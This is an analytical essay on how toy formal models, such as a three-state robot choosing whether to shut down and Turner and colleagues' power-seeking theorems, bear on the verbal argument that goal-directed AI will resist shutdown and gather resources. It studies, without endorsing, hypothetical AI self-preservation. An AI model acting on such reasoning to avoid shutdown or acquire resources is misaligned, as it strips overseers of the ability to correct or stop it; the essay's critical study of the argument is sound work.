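# How simple formal models can support informal arguments about advanced AI

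## Verbal arguments, formal models and the gap between them

Many arguments about advanced AI start as verbal arguments, meaning reasoning in ordinary language whose terms and steps are not mathematically exact. Often a researcher then adds a formal model, a set of exactly stated assumptions from which results follow by proof or calculation. It might be a game between a human and a robot, or a theorem about agents that always choose the best available action. Most such models are toy models, which are deliberately unrealistic and simple enough for someone to work out their behavior completely. A model's target is the real system, or class of systems, that the modeler hopes to learn about.

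Toy models are common outside AI too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives a model of predators and prey in ecology and a model of segregated housing in the social sciences as typical examples, and notes that toy models usually predict poorly. Philosophers have therefore asked what else toy models might be good for. The question is harder for advanced AI, because much of what the models are meant to represent does not exist yet.

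### The argument in words

One well-known argument holds that AI systems with almost any goal will gather resources and resist shutdown. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) opened his version with a chess-playing robot, writing that without special precautions "it will resist being turned off", copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot needs no malice or fear of death to do this. It can't play chess when it is off, so the goal of playing good chess gives it a reason to stay on. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to roughly that reasoning. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, and that people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

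The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its general form in *The Superintelligent Will* and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals, the things they pursue for their own sake, would find the same means useful, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Bostrom argued that an agent whose final goal extends into the future can often make that goal more likely to be achieved if it still exists later. It therefore has an instrumental reason to keep existing, even if it doesn't value its survival for its own sake. It has a similar reason to acquire resources, since with good enough technology it can turn matter, energy and computing power to almost any end.

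So far, the argument shows only that the agent has a reason to act. To predict what the agent will probably do, Bostrom added that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize the reasons it has. He also cautioned that an agent without easy means of acquiring resources may not find the effort worthwhile, that powerful rivals complicate the prediction, and that knowing which means an agent will pursue is not enough to predict its specific actions.

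Some people find these claims obvious and others find them preposterous. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes this split and offers a formal model to put "mathematical weight" behind the intuitive claims. It concludes that the model shows the intuitions to be correct, "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". That condition is easy to overlook, and the mathematics does not show that it holds.

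### A robot with three states

The usual tool for this work is the Markov decision process, a formal description of an agent that makes a series of choices. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and choice. A very small Markov decision process is enough to show what a formal version of the shutdown argument looks like.

A state is everything the model specifies about the situation at one moment. This robot has three states: Desk, Workshop and Off. An action is something the robot can do in a state. At Desk and in Workshop, it can stay, cross to the other room, or shut down. Every action in Off leaves the robot there, so Off is a terminal state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Ignoring the choice of action in Off, which has no effect, the robot has nine possible policies, because it has three choices in each of two rooms.

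The model represents the robot's goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The robot receives that number as a reward for every time step it spends in the state. Later rewards count for less because the model multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ (the discount rate) lies between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher total discounted reward.

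Suppose the robot starts at Desk, γ is 0.9, and the rewards are 2 for Desk, 5 for Workshop and 0 for Off. Staying at Desk forever is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. Moving to Workshop and staying there is worth 2 + 45 = 47. Shutting down is worth only the 2 already earned at Desk, so the optimal robot moves to Workshop.

The method works for any rewards. The robot always collects the reward for Desk first. Settling in a state with reward r then adds r × γ/(1 − γ), and the multiplier is the same for all three states. Moving between states yields a weighted average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. So for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the optimal robot goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there. If the three rewards are all different, they can be ranked in six ways, and the optimal robot never enters Off in the four where Off is not ranked highest.

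In the formal version, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals when they are counted this way. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a far more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The three-state robot is about the smallest instance of that result.

So far each action has had only one possible outcome. Suppose instead that crossing the doorway has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the robot and leaving it in Off. The expected utility of crossing is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability: 0.9 × 47 + 0.1 × 2 = 42.5. Staying is still worth only 20, so the robot crosses. If the reward in Workshop were 2.1 instead of 5, crossing would be worth 20.9 without the danger but only about 19 with it, so the robot would stay. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, according to one fixed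 utility function. The optimal robot is one, with discounted reward as its utility.

The other half of the verbal argument, about resources, does not follow from this model. Crossing to Workshop is optimal in only two of the six orders, the same as shutting down. To represent resources, a modeler has to make Workshop lead to other rooms. With eight more rooms that the robot can reach only through Workshop and can stay in, there are eleven states, and the highest reward is in Workshop or beyond it for nine elevenths of all orders. In those orders, a robot with γ close enough to 1 will head that way. Off is best for only one eleventh. The model now represents "resources" as "access to more states", which is a reasonable translation but not the same concept.

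### What the calculation leaves open

This arithmetic does not by itself establish a conclusion about AI, though it is easy to move from one to the other. The assumptions are that the robot has these states and actions, that its rewards are fixed, that it chooses optimally, and that every order of rewards counts equally. The derivation is the comparison of sums, which can be wrong only if there is a mistake in the algebra. The result is the statement about four of the six orders. The claim about the target is that AI systems with almost any goal will resist shutdown. Someone can accept the assumptions for the sake of argument, check the derivation and grant the result without believing that claim.

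Several words change meaning between the formal result and the informal claim. "Resist" is the clearest example. The model contains no human and no switch that anyone else could press. Shutdown is one of the robot's own actions, and "avoids" means only "does not choose". A modeler can relabel that action "comply with a request to shut down" without changing the math, but the derivation does not support that interpretation.

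The phrase "most goals" also changes meaning, from a count of orderings in the model to what sounds like a probability in the verbal argument. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this gap, noting that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so nobody should treat a real system's rewards as a random draw. For example, a designer who gives Off the highest reward gets a robot that shuts down at once. They added that it may be hard to find reward functions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking, but this is a point about engineering that their theorems do not establish.

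The term "AI systems" is also broader than the theorem, which covers only optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expected their main conclusions to hold for such policies too. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents who care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses finite decision trees instead of a Markov decision process. It argues that the predictive value of such results depends on whether future agents will have opportunities to acquire absolute or near-absolute power, which is an empirical question.

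### Three claims, of which the model addresses one

The economist Robert Sugden noticed the same gap in his own field. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) examines two celebrated models, one of them Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation in American cities. Schelling asked his readers to scatter dimes and pennies over an eight-by-eight grid, leaving some squares empty, and to set a threshold for each coin, for example that at least a third of its neighbors be of its own type. Readers then move each coin that falls short to the nearest empty square where it would meet the threshold, and repeat until every coin meets it. The dimes and pennies end up in sharply separated blocks, even though the threshold requires far less separation.

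Sugden found that arguments of this kind contain three claims. The first is that some regularity R occurs, such as segregation in cities. The second is that some factor F operates, such as people's preference not to be heavily outnumbered by neighbors of another group. The third is that F causes R. Schelling supported the first two claims with informal observation, such as how baseball players choose tables in a training-camp cafeteria. He used the grid to support only the third.

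The shutdown argument has the same structure. R is that advanced AI systems resist shutdown and gather resources. F is that these systems choose whatever best serves a goal about the future, in situations where shutdown would remove most of their options. The causal claim is that they resist shutdown because they choose this way.

The causal claim can be checked in the three-state model by removing F and seeing whether R persists. If the robot picks among its three actions at random, the chance that it is still on after ten steps is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 percent, and it will eventually end up in Off. The optimal robot stays on permanently in four of the six orders. If the robot is still optimal but γ is set to 0, so that only the present moment counts, all three actions tie and nothing favors staying on. This matches the condition in Bostrom's verbal argument that the goal must extend into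 the future. Pursuit of a future goal therefore does cause R in this model. The derivation establishes no more than that, because the modeler put F into the model and R is the behavior of an imaginary robot.

Schelling could leave the rest to observation, since anyone could look at a map of Chicago. Sugden's pattern for explanation has three premises: F causes R in the model, F operates in the real world, and R occurs in the real world. The conclusion is that there is reason to believe F causes R in the real world too. In his pattern for prediction, R's occurrence in the real world is the conclusion instead of a premise.

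Arguments about advanced AI mostly follow the pattern for prediction. Tests on present systems can provide evidence about R, but the verbal claim also covers more capable systems, so it needs a further argument that the findings will carry over to them. F is also uncertain, because we don't know whether future systems will make choices that maximize a fixed, long-range goal. The argument therefore depends more on its formal model than Schelling's did on his grid, and there are fewer observations to support it.

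### Picture or reason

A formal model supports a verbal claim when learning the model's result should raise a reasonable person's confidence in the claim. It merely illustrates the claim when it makes the claim easier to grasp but gives no new reason to believe it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conceded that readers who already found Omohundro's argument obvious would find their theorems trivial. The theorems might therefore only restate in symbols what those readers already believed, but they might also give a doubter something firmer than intuition.

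A yes or no is too coarse in any case, because a model might deliver any of five things. For the shutdown argument, they claim the following:

- An illustration claims nothing about real AI systems, and only helps people understand the argument.
- A possibility claims that an AI system could come to avoid shutdown because of the goal it pursues.
- A causal hypothesis to test claims that, in systems of some stated kind, pursuit of a goal produces avoidance of shutdown, and it awaits evidence.
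- A tendency claims that pursuit of a goal pushes systems toward avoiding shutdown, although other causes may outweigh the push.
- An actual explanation claims that particular systems did avoid shutdown, and that pursuit of a goal is what brought it about.

Verbal arguments often shift between predictions and claims about tendencies without saying so. Omohundro's statement that a chess robot "will resist" being shut down sounds like a flat prediction. Yet the abstract for Omohundro (2007), in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, defines the drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A single chess robot that was built with no special precautions and shut down without resisting would refute the prediction, but the claim about tendencies could still hold after many such cases, provided someone could identify what had counteracted the drive in each.

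## Can a derivation support a claim about the world at all?

Someone who checks the three-state calculation learns nothing about any actual machine. The modeler chose the rooms, the actions and the rewards, and the rest is arithmetic. This suggests a general argument that toy models can only illustrate:

1. Deriving a result from a model involves no new observation of the world.
2. Only a new observation can support a claim about the world.
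3. So deriving a result from a model supports no claim about the world.

If both premises are true, so is the conclusion. The conclusion would also apply to much more than toy models, since an engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold involves no new observation either.

Premise 1 looks right. Sugden ran Schelling's segregation rule on a computer and confirmed that sharply separated blocks emerge. But he watched only a program following the rule. He learned what the rule implies, and he could have learned that even if there were no cities.

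Premise 2 fails. Suppose a teacher has 23 pupils and guesses that the chance that two of them share a birthday is one in ten. A colleague then shows her the calculation. The second pupil's birthday differs from the first's with probability 364/365, the third's differs from both with probability 363/365, and so on down to 343/365 for the last pupil. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.49, so the chance of at least one shared birthday is about 0.51. The teacher should now be far more confident that two of her pupils share a birthday, though she has observed nothing new about them.

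She already believed that birthdays fall roughly evenly over 365 days and that one pupil's birthday has no bearing on another's, which is all the calculation assumes, but she hadn't worked out what those beliefs implied. People don't instantly see every consequence of their beliefs, so a proof can surprise them. Premise 2 would be true of a reasoner who did. People can rightly become more confident in a conclusion when they learn that it follows from what they believe, and less confident when they learn that it doesn't. Schelling had the second case in mind when he wrote, in a passage that Sugden quotes, that very simple demonstrations can sometimes discredit claims beginning "It stands to reason that".

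A defender of the argument could retreat to the weaker premise that all support for claims about the world ultimately comes from observation. That premise is plausible, but it no longer leads to the conclusion. The teacher's beliefs about birthdays rest on past observation, and the calculation extended that support to a claim she had not thought through. Sugden describes a structural engineer in the same position, who knows the general theory of structures but not what it implies for a new design. If the theory is true, the engineer's model can replace a physical test.

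That condition is much harder to meet for advanced AI than for bridges. A derivation gives its conclusion only as much support as its assumptions have, and no theory of how future AI systems will make choices is as well tested as the theory of structures.

### How a proof can lower confidence

In most verbal arguments about AI, the premises might be false and the conclusion might not follow from them. A proof can fix the second problem, but sometimes only by adding premises.

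In the argument about the chess robot, the premise is that the robot will choose whatever best serves a goal it can pursue only while it is on, and the conclusion is that it will avoid shutdown. Suppose a reader gives the premise a probability of 0.8 and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the conclusion follows from it. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The probability that the premise is true and the conclusion follows from it is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

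A researcher now builds a model and proves the conclusion. The reader checks the proof and finds no mistake, so the inference becomes certain. However, the proof assumes something the verbal version left out, that the robot loses nothing by avoiding shutdown. This is true of the three-state robot, which always succeeds in staying on and loses nothing by doing so. A real chess robot might lose more playing time by fighting its owners than by accepting an hour's shutdown. The reader thinks this assumption has a 0.5 chance of being true if the first premise is true. The argument's probability is now 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.40.

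Nothing went wrong with the formalization. The 0.6 was a rough guess at the probability that the argument had no serious gap. The proof replaced that guess with a specific assumption, which the reader gave a probability below 0.6. If the reader had given it 0.7, the total would have risen to 0.56. In general, a proof raises confidence in an argument only if the assumptions it exposes are, taken together, more probable than the reader had thought the inference was. Assumptions that each look fairly safe can fail this test. For example, two independent assumptions at 0.75 each have only about a 0.56 probability of both being true, which would lower the total to 0.45.

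The 0.40 counts only this argument's contribution, so it is a minimum for the conclusion's probability. The robot might avoid shutdown for some other reason, such as having learned to imitate people who resist being stopped. If the reader thinks the conclusion has a 0.3 chance of being true when the argument fails, their overall confidence falls from about 0.64 (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.3) to 0.58 (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.3). Someone with strong independent evidence for the conclusion would lower their confidence by less.

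A correct proof of a claim can therefore be a reason to believe the claim less. This happens when the proof exposes assumptions that were hidden in the verbal argument, and those assumptions are too doubtful to justify readers' earlier confidence. Readers who had already noticed the assumptions and checked that the conclusion followed from them have no reason to change their minds.

### Studying the model for its own sake

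The teacher and the engineer can rely on their calculations because they have good reason to believe their assumptions are at least approximately true. But a toy model's assumptions are often plainly false of the thing it models. Some philosophers have concluded that much theoretical modeling is better understood as making no claim about the world.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics whom Sugden discusses, called this kind of work conceptual exploration. It is the study of a model's internal properties, leaving aside how the model relates to the real world. Such work can be valuable. Sugden's examples include Paul Samuelson's demonstration that most of the conventional theory of consumer demand follows from a few axioms about consistent choice, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's study of poker strategies, which later proved useful in very different fields.

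Sugden tested this reading on George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which sellers know the quality of their own cars and buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. In the model, no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a potential buyer than to its owner. Read as pure exploration, this result is a discovery about economic theory. It shows that standard results about markets depend heavily on the assumption that buyers and sellers are equally well informed, and the used cars are only a story to help the reader understand it.

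Sugden rejected that reading because Akerlof went on to discuss insurance, credit and the employment of minorities, which would be pointless if he were making no claim about the world. Sugden compared such models to concept cars at a motor show, whose makers are confident that something similar will work even though the cars are not finished products.

The theorem of Turner and colleagues can be read in both ways. As conceptual exploration, it is a discovery about Markov decision processes that would keep its value even if nobody ever built an advanced AI system. It can also be read as a concept car, a proposal for explaining how such systems will behave. Only this second reading makes the theorem relevant to the shutdown argument, and the reading needs support that the proof does not provide.

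### When a model only feels like an explanation

The philosopher Julian Reiss argued that economists' usual view of their models is contradictory. In *It's Just a Feeling*, Alexandrova and Northcott summarize his explanation paradox as three claims that are each attractive but cannot all be true: economic models are false, they are nevertheless explanatory, and only true accounts explain.

Alexandrova and Northcott reject the claim that the models explain. A causal explanation identifies what actually caused an event, and they argue that a false model doesn't do this. Physics also uses false assumptions, such as frictionless planes, but physicists can combine results about those planes with what they know about friction to predict what will happen. Alexandrova and Northcott find no comparable success in economics. Their main example is auction design, where mistakes are costly and easy to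 see. Models imply that open auctions help bidders exchange information and so lead to a more efficient allocation. But adding one small detail that the models omit, such as items that are worth more together than apart, sets off a chain of further effects. Careful auction designers therefore use the models to think of causal hypotheses, which they then test by experiment.

Alexandrova and Northcott suggest that the models seem to explain so much because people mistake a loss of surprise for an explanation. Harold Hotelling's model of competing firms, for example, gives many readers the sense that they understand why rival shops open next door to each other. But changing one assumption about costs from linear to quadratic reverses the model's prediction. Most readers would have thought that assumption irrelevant, so they understood the result less well than they felt they did. Alexandrova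 and Northcott also cite the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who likened the "aha" feeling of explanation to orgasm, since evolution provided one to make us form theories and the other to make us have babies. They point out that nobody would treat an orgasm as proof of a pregnancy and argue that the "aha" feeling is no better as proof of an explanation, though they allow that such feelings are fallible evidence.

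In *Economic theory and empirical science* (2021), Northcott makes the broader complaint that economics over-invests in orthodox theory despite its recent turn toward empirical work.

This criticism also applies to models of AI. When an AI system avoids being switched off, the cause may be quite different from the one in the three-state robot model, such as an ambiguous instruction, but someone who has just worked through the model will be tempted to think it explains the incident. Still, Alexandrova and Northcott are criticizing the claim that models explain, and a model can change someone's confidence without explaining anything, as the proof about the chess robot did by exposing an assumption.

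### Chameleons

*Chameleons* (2020), by the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer, describes a more specific abuse, in which people apply a model's conclusions to the real world without enough criticism, although its assumptions have only a dubious connection to that world. Pfleiderer calls such a model a chameleon. An earlier version of the essay, published in Spanish as *Camaleones* (2014), opens with the joke about the shipwrecked economist who proposes to open a can of soup by assuming a can opener, which Pfleiderer notes will not open a real can.

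He has no objection to what he calls bookshelf models, which only show that certain results follow from certain assumptions. But he thinks anyone who uses a model to learn about the world should first filter it by asking whether its assumptions fit what we already know and whether it leaves out anything important. Supporters of a chameleon avoid this filter. They present the model as relevant to policy, but when a critic attacks its assumptions, they answer that it is only a theoretical model, or that all models are unrealistic.

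Pfleiderer describes how this happens. An economist, Q, shows that X follows from certain assumptions. Other people cite the work as "Q shows that X" and leave out the assumptions. Soon X sounds like a plausible claim about the world, and some people insist on taking it seriously until somebody refutes it with data. The same could easily happen to the shutdown argument. "Turner and colleagues proved that AI systems will seek power" leaves out both the restriction to optimal policies and the way of counting goals. People could misuse models with reassuring results in the same way. A designer could show that a robot shuts down when Off has the highest reward, and others could cite this as proof that the shutdown problem is solved.

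Pfleiderer also warns against theoretical cherry-picking, or choosing assumptions because they produce the desired result. A skilled modeler can find assumptions that lead to almost any conclusion, so the existence of a model that implies X is very weak evidence for X. The assumptions are more informative, and Pfleiderer accepts that working backward from a result can be useful because it shows what would have to be true for the result to hold.

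How strict the filter should be depends on what the model is for. A Japanese blog post on the essay, himaginary's *カメレオン* (2014), quotes the economist Paul Krugman's response that the right question is "Is it realistic enough for what I'm trying to do?" The three-state robot is realistic enough to refute the claim that only a machine with a survival instinct could avoid shutdown, but not to estimate how many AI systems will avoid it. Pfleiderer's filter also works less well for advanced AI than for banking, because it relies on background knowledge, which is much scarcer for systems nobody has built.

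### Understanding, accuracy and analogy

Other philosophers and economists think toy models can do more than the sceptics allow. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) argue that such models are more than "mathematized science fiction" because they can give scientists understanding, though the kind of understanding depends on what theory, if any, the model is based on.

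Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model embedded if it belongs to a well-confirmed general theory. For example, a model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet applies Newton's mechanics, and it correctly gives the planet's orbit as roughly an ellipse. Under certain conditions, an embedded model can help scientists understand how something actually happens. Autonomous toy models, such as Schelling's grid model of segregation, don't belong to a well-confirmed general theory. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that some of them are best read as helping us understand only how something could happen.

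Like Schelling's grid, the three-state robot is not an embedded model. It applies a general theory, the mathematics of optimal choice, but nobody has confirmed that this theory describes how advanced AI systems behave. If researchers did confirm it, the model would become embedded and would deserve more trust, even though its equations would not change.

The philosopher James Nguyen argues in *It's not a game* (2019) that toy models pose no special puzzle. They look inaccurate only if we assume that an accurate model must resemble its target. Nguyen thinks a model's accuracy depends on how people interpret it, so a model can distort its target without misrepresenting it. Toy models trade precision for generality. The three-state robot is a very poor description of a real machine if we take the rooms literally. But we could interpret the model as the claim that an agent pursuing a goal will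 avoid shutdown when it can do better by staying on. That claim might be accurate, but the interpretation does not show that it is. Nguyen's account answers the objection that toy models must be false, but leaves open how to find out whether a particular one is accurate.

In *Economic Models as Analogies*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) propose that economists' knowledge consists partly of cases, much as a doctor's or a lawyer's does. On this view, a model is a theoretical case that economists compare with a new problem, as they would a historical episode or an experiment. They say that models viewed this way "cannot be wrong" as long as the mathematics is correct (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why economics is case-based*).

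That protects the model but not the person who applies it. Pfleiderer replies in a footnote that everything then depends on how strong the analogy is, which depends on how well the model passes his filter. For the chess robot, the strength of the analogy would depend on whether the real machine pursues one goal consistently and on what it would lose by resisting. Someone would have to study the machine to find out.

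### What an illustration is good for

A model that supports no claim about the world can still be useful. It can make an argument easier to grasp and give people who disagree something definite to disagree about. With the three-state robot, a critic who says "I don't believe AI will resist shutdown" can say whether they reject the assumption that the robot's goal is fixed, that it chooses optimally, or that it can escape without penalty. Such a model can also suggest an experiment, such as increasing the penalty for resistance and observing whether an AI agent resists less often.

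The simplicity that makes an illustration clear can also make it misleading. To display one cause, a modeler removes everything that might interfere with it, so the effect looks extreme. In Akerlof's model the used-car market collapses completely, whereas real used cars sell every day. Sugden took Akerlof to be describing a tendency that lowers the average quality of the cars on sale without ending trade. Similarly, in the three-state model nothing interferes with a robot that stays on. A reader who forgets what the modeler removed will expect real systems to resist shutdown more reliably than the argument supports.

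## Idealization and its removal

In its basic version, the three-state robot never breaks down, never chooses badly and incurs no penalty for staying on. Each of these is an idealization, an assumption the modeler adopts deliberately, knowing it is false of the target. Nearly every model contains idealizations, so their presence alone is no reason to reject a model, but it matters whether the result depends on them. The most direct way to find out is de-idealization, which means replacing a false assumption with a more realistic one and checking whether the result still holds.

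### Galileo's falling bodies

The philosopher Ernan McMullin described the classic version of this method in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). A scientist distorts a situation to make it tractable or to isolate one cause, then removes the distortions one at a time. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, quotes McMullin's distinction between construct idealization, which simplifies the model, and causal idealization, which simplifies the physical situation, as Galileo did by rolling balls down a very smooth plane.

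A falling body shows how to remove an idealization. Without air resistance, a body dropped from rest would reach a speed of gt after t seconds, where g is about 9.8 meters per second squared. Adding air resistance proportional to the body's speed v removes that idealization. For a body of unit mass, the acceleration is then g − μv, where μ measures the resistance, and the speed after t seconds is (g/μ)(1 − e^(−μt)). Bakshi, following the philosopher John Norton, expands this speed as gt − gμt²/2 + gμ²t³/6 − …, which approaches gt as μ approaches zero.

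When μ is 0.1, the speed after one second is 9.3 meters per second, against 9.8 without air. After thirty seconds it is 93, whereas the idealized formula gives 294. The corrected model therefore gives a reason to trust the simple formula for short falls and shows when the formula becomes unreliable.

McMullin thought that when scientists can keep improving a model in this way, the original probably fitted its subject's real structure fairly well. Bakshi calls part of this argument "a cheap way out". The worry is reasonable, since a modeler with enough freedom can adjust almost any starting model to fit the data. McMullin answered that the additions must not be ad hoc. Air resistance meets that condition because physicists can measure it separately.

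### Leaving out and distorting

Many philosophers separate idealization from abstraction, which means leaving a feature out without saying anything false about it. *Deidealization* (Knuuttila and Morgan 2019) describes the distinction as one between distorting and subtracting. Leaving the falling body's color out of the equation is an abstraction, while setting μ to zero is an idealization, because air does resist. In a mathematical model the two can be hard to tell apart. A modeler who leaves out the robot's owner may intend to make no claim about owners, but the derivation proceeds as if the robot had none.

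The philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguished Galilean idealization from two other kinds. In minimalist idealization, the modeler includes only the core causes of a phenomenon and has no plan to add the rest. Weisberg's example is Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas. Theorists often explain it by assuming that gas molecules never collide. Molecules do collide, but in a low-pressure gas the collisions don't affect this relationship. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models of the same thing, each useful for some purposes, without expecting to merge them into one.

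These kinds of idealization need different defenses. Someone who offers the three-state robot as a Galilean idealization has to correct it later. Someone who offers it as a minimalist model doesn't have to correct it, but has to show now that the omitted factors make no difference. Physicists can show this for molecular collisions. It is harder to show for what a robot would lose by resisting shutdown, because that could plainly change what the robot does.

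### What a cause contributes by itself

In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright defends unrealistic assumptions that isolate the effect of a single cause. She argues that criticizing an economic model for being unrealistic can be like criticizing Galileo for making his plane too smooth. Galileo wanted to learn what the earth's pull contributes to a body's motion, so he had to remove everything else that might affect that motion. Cartwright calls such a stable contribution a capacity, or a tendency.

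Her main example is a model by the economist Christopher Pissarides, in which workers may lose skills while unemployed. Firms then expect less profit from hiring and create fewer jobs. In the model, unemployment in one period depends on unemployment in the previous period if and only if workers lose skills. The model is meant to isolate the contribution of skill loss to unemployment. Cartwright doesn't conclude that skill loss is usually followed by lasting unemployment in real economies, because other causes could offset it every time.

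A contribution measured in isolation is useful elsewhere only if the cause contributes the same effect when other causes are present. Forces in mechanics meet this condition: the earth's pull contributes the same acceleration with or without air, so we can subtract the effect of air resistance and write a falling body's acceleration as g − μv. John Stuart Mill, from whom Cartwright takes the idea of tendencies, recognized that causes don't always combine this way. For example, water has few of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. Cartwright finds no general rule for combining tendencies in economics, so economists have to work out how they combine in each case.

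The same problem arises for the shutdown argument. In the earlier example, moving to Workshop was worth 47 and shutting down was worth 2, so staying on was better by 45. Suppose the owner adds an immediate bonus for shutting down on request. A bonus of 30 is too small to change the robot's choice and a bonus of 50 is enough, but both leave the original push of 45 toward staying on in place. If the owner instead retrains the robot so that it no longer values being in Workshop, the push disappears, and adding the two influences together would give the wrong answer. "Goals push toward avoiding shutdown" is a claim about a capacity, and it helps with prediction only if training works more like the bonus, which leaves the push in place, than like the retraining, which removes it.

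Cartwright also describes a trade-off between identifying a general contribution and predicting what will happen. A very unrealistic experiment of the right kind reveals a contribution that may operate almost everywhere, but we can't predict from it what will happen anywhere else. A realistic test of a prototype lets us predict what will happen, but only in situations like the test. Experiments in between are usually of little use for either purpose.

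### When the structure produces the result

Cartwright's defense covers only assumptions that remove other causes. She suspects that many economic models also depend on assumptions of a different kind, which the modeler needs to complete the derivation.

The reason, she argues, is that economists agree on very few general principles, such as that people maximize their utility. Little follows from these alone, so modelers add detailed structure. In Robert Lucas's model of how money affects output, the same number of people are born in each period and everyone lives for exactly two periods. Nobody can store goods, and trade takes place in two markets that cannot communicate. The simplest version of Pissarides's model has about 16 assumptions.

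Cartwright illustrates the danger with an experiment on inertia. An experimenter wants to know how a body moves when no force acts on it, so she polishes a surface until there is almost no friction. But the surface is a sphere, and the body travels around it in great circles. She still hasn't isolated inertia, because the path also depends on the shape of the surface. Cartwright calls such a result over-constrained.

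A model's result can depend on details that would not affect a real experiment. If Lucas's economy existed, the number of markets might have no causal influence on the outcome, and an experimenter could reasonably ignore it. But a model's outcome is derived from its assumptions, so if the proof uses the number of markets, the result depends on that number, whether or not it matters in that way in real economies.

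The three-state robot has this weakness, because the claim that it avoids shutdown for "most goals" depends partly on how the modeler lists the states. With one way of being off, the robot avoids shutdown in four of the six orders of rewards. Suppose the modeler instead distinguishes two ways of being off, plugged in and unplugged, and lets the robot choose either one from either room. The robot is now on in two of the four states, so an "on" state ranks highest in half of the orders. With three ways of being off, the share falls to two fifths. The robot pursues its goal in the same way in all three versions. The causal claim that the robot stays on because doing so serves its goal doesn't depend on the list of states, and is better supported for that reason.

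### Why modelers often cannot go back

In Galileo's case, removing the idealization meant changing one number, μ, from zero to a positive value. Knuuttila and Morgan argue that idealizations usually can't be reversed this simply. Scientists often begin with a simple model instead of subtracting parts from the full situation, so they have no full situation to return to.

The economist Marcel Boumans found three conditions implicit in the phrase "other things being equal". The modeler treats some factors as absent even though they have an influence, neglects others that seem too small to matter, and holds the rest constant. Restoring the absent factors may be impossible if there are too many to list, and if they depend on one another, adding them changes the parts already in the model.

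Knuuttila and Morgan therefore describe de-idealization as four kinds of constructive work. The examples here apply them to the robot:

- Recomposing means rearranging the model's causal parts. If the modeler adds an owner who watches for resistance, the robot's best choice depends on what the owner will do, so the problem becomes a game between two players.
- Reformulating means changing the mathematics. If the robot's rewards depend on what it did yesterday, the three states no longer contain everything the calculation needs.
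- Concretizing means giving an abstract concept a definite meaning. The modeler must decide what in a real machine corresponds to "reward".
- Situating means fitting the model to a particular setting, such as a warehouse robot or a program that writes software.

Each step requires new choices, so a modeler who takes all four has built a new model and can't assume that the old result holds in it. Auction designers faced a similar problem and turned to experiments.

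Philosophers often defend an idealized model by dividing it into an accurate part that does the explaining and a harmless false part. In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (2018) and *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (2019), Rice argues that many models cannot be divided like this because the distortions run through the whole model.

One of Rice's examples concerns eiders, Arctic sea ducks that dive for mussels. Diving yields the most energy in the middle of the tidal cycle, when currents are slack, yet the ducks often dive most at the beginning and end. Biologists divided a 372-minute cycle into one-minute steps and calculated the sequence of diving and resting that would gain the most energy overall. Once they included the time a duck needs for digestion, the best sequence resembled what real eiders do. Models of this kind explain a behavior as the product of natural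 selection. But they typically assume an infinite population, asexual reproduction and offspring identical to their parents, so they misdescribe that process. The mathematics wouldn't work without such assumptions. Rice thinks these models can still show how a behavior depends on constraints and trade-offs, because very different systems can share the same large-scale patterns.

The robot model similarly depends on optimal choice throughout. A modeler can make the robot err occasionally, but an error is a departure from the best policy, which exists only because the robot has a fixed goal. A real system without a fixed goal would have no best policy to depart from. Judging how closely AI agents resemble maximizers therefore requires separate evidence. Rice's appeal to shared patterns would help only if someone showed that real AI systems and optimal robots share those patterns.

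### Checking against something more realistic

In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) accept much of this criticism but still defend checking idealizations. They argue that philosophers have idealized de-idealization by demanding that it lead back to a complete representation of the target, which no scientist has. By that standard, physicists in the 1920s could not have justified using Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, because nobody yet knew what a proton contains.

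Luo and Chua ask for less. They argue that a model is partly justified if scientists can show that it is close to something more realistic in the respects that matter for its purpose, even if the more realistic thing is also idealized. For example, a stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms swing during a walk, but useless for studying facial expressions. Luo and Chua describe several ways to show closeness, all taken from physics.

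Intra-model de-idealization stays within one family of equations. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant. It treats molecules as taking up no space and exerting no forces on each other. The van der Waals equation, (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, adds a constant a for the forces and a constant b for the space. As a and b approach zero, it turns into the ideal gas law, so physicists can use it to show that the simpler law is safe to use at low pressure and high temperature. The van der Waals equation is itself inaccurate, but accurate enough to show this.

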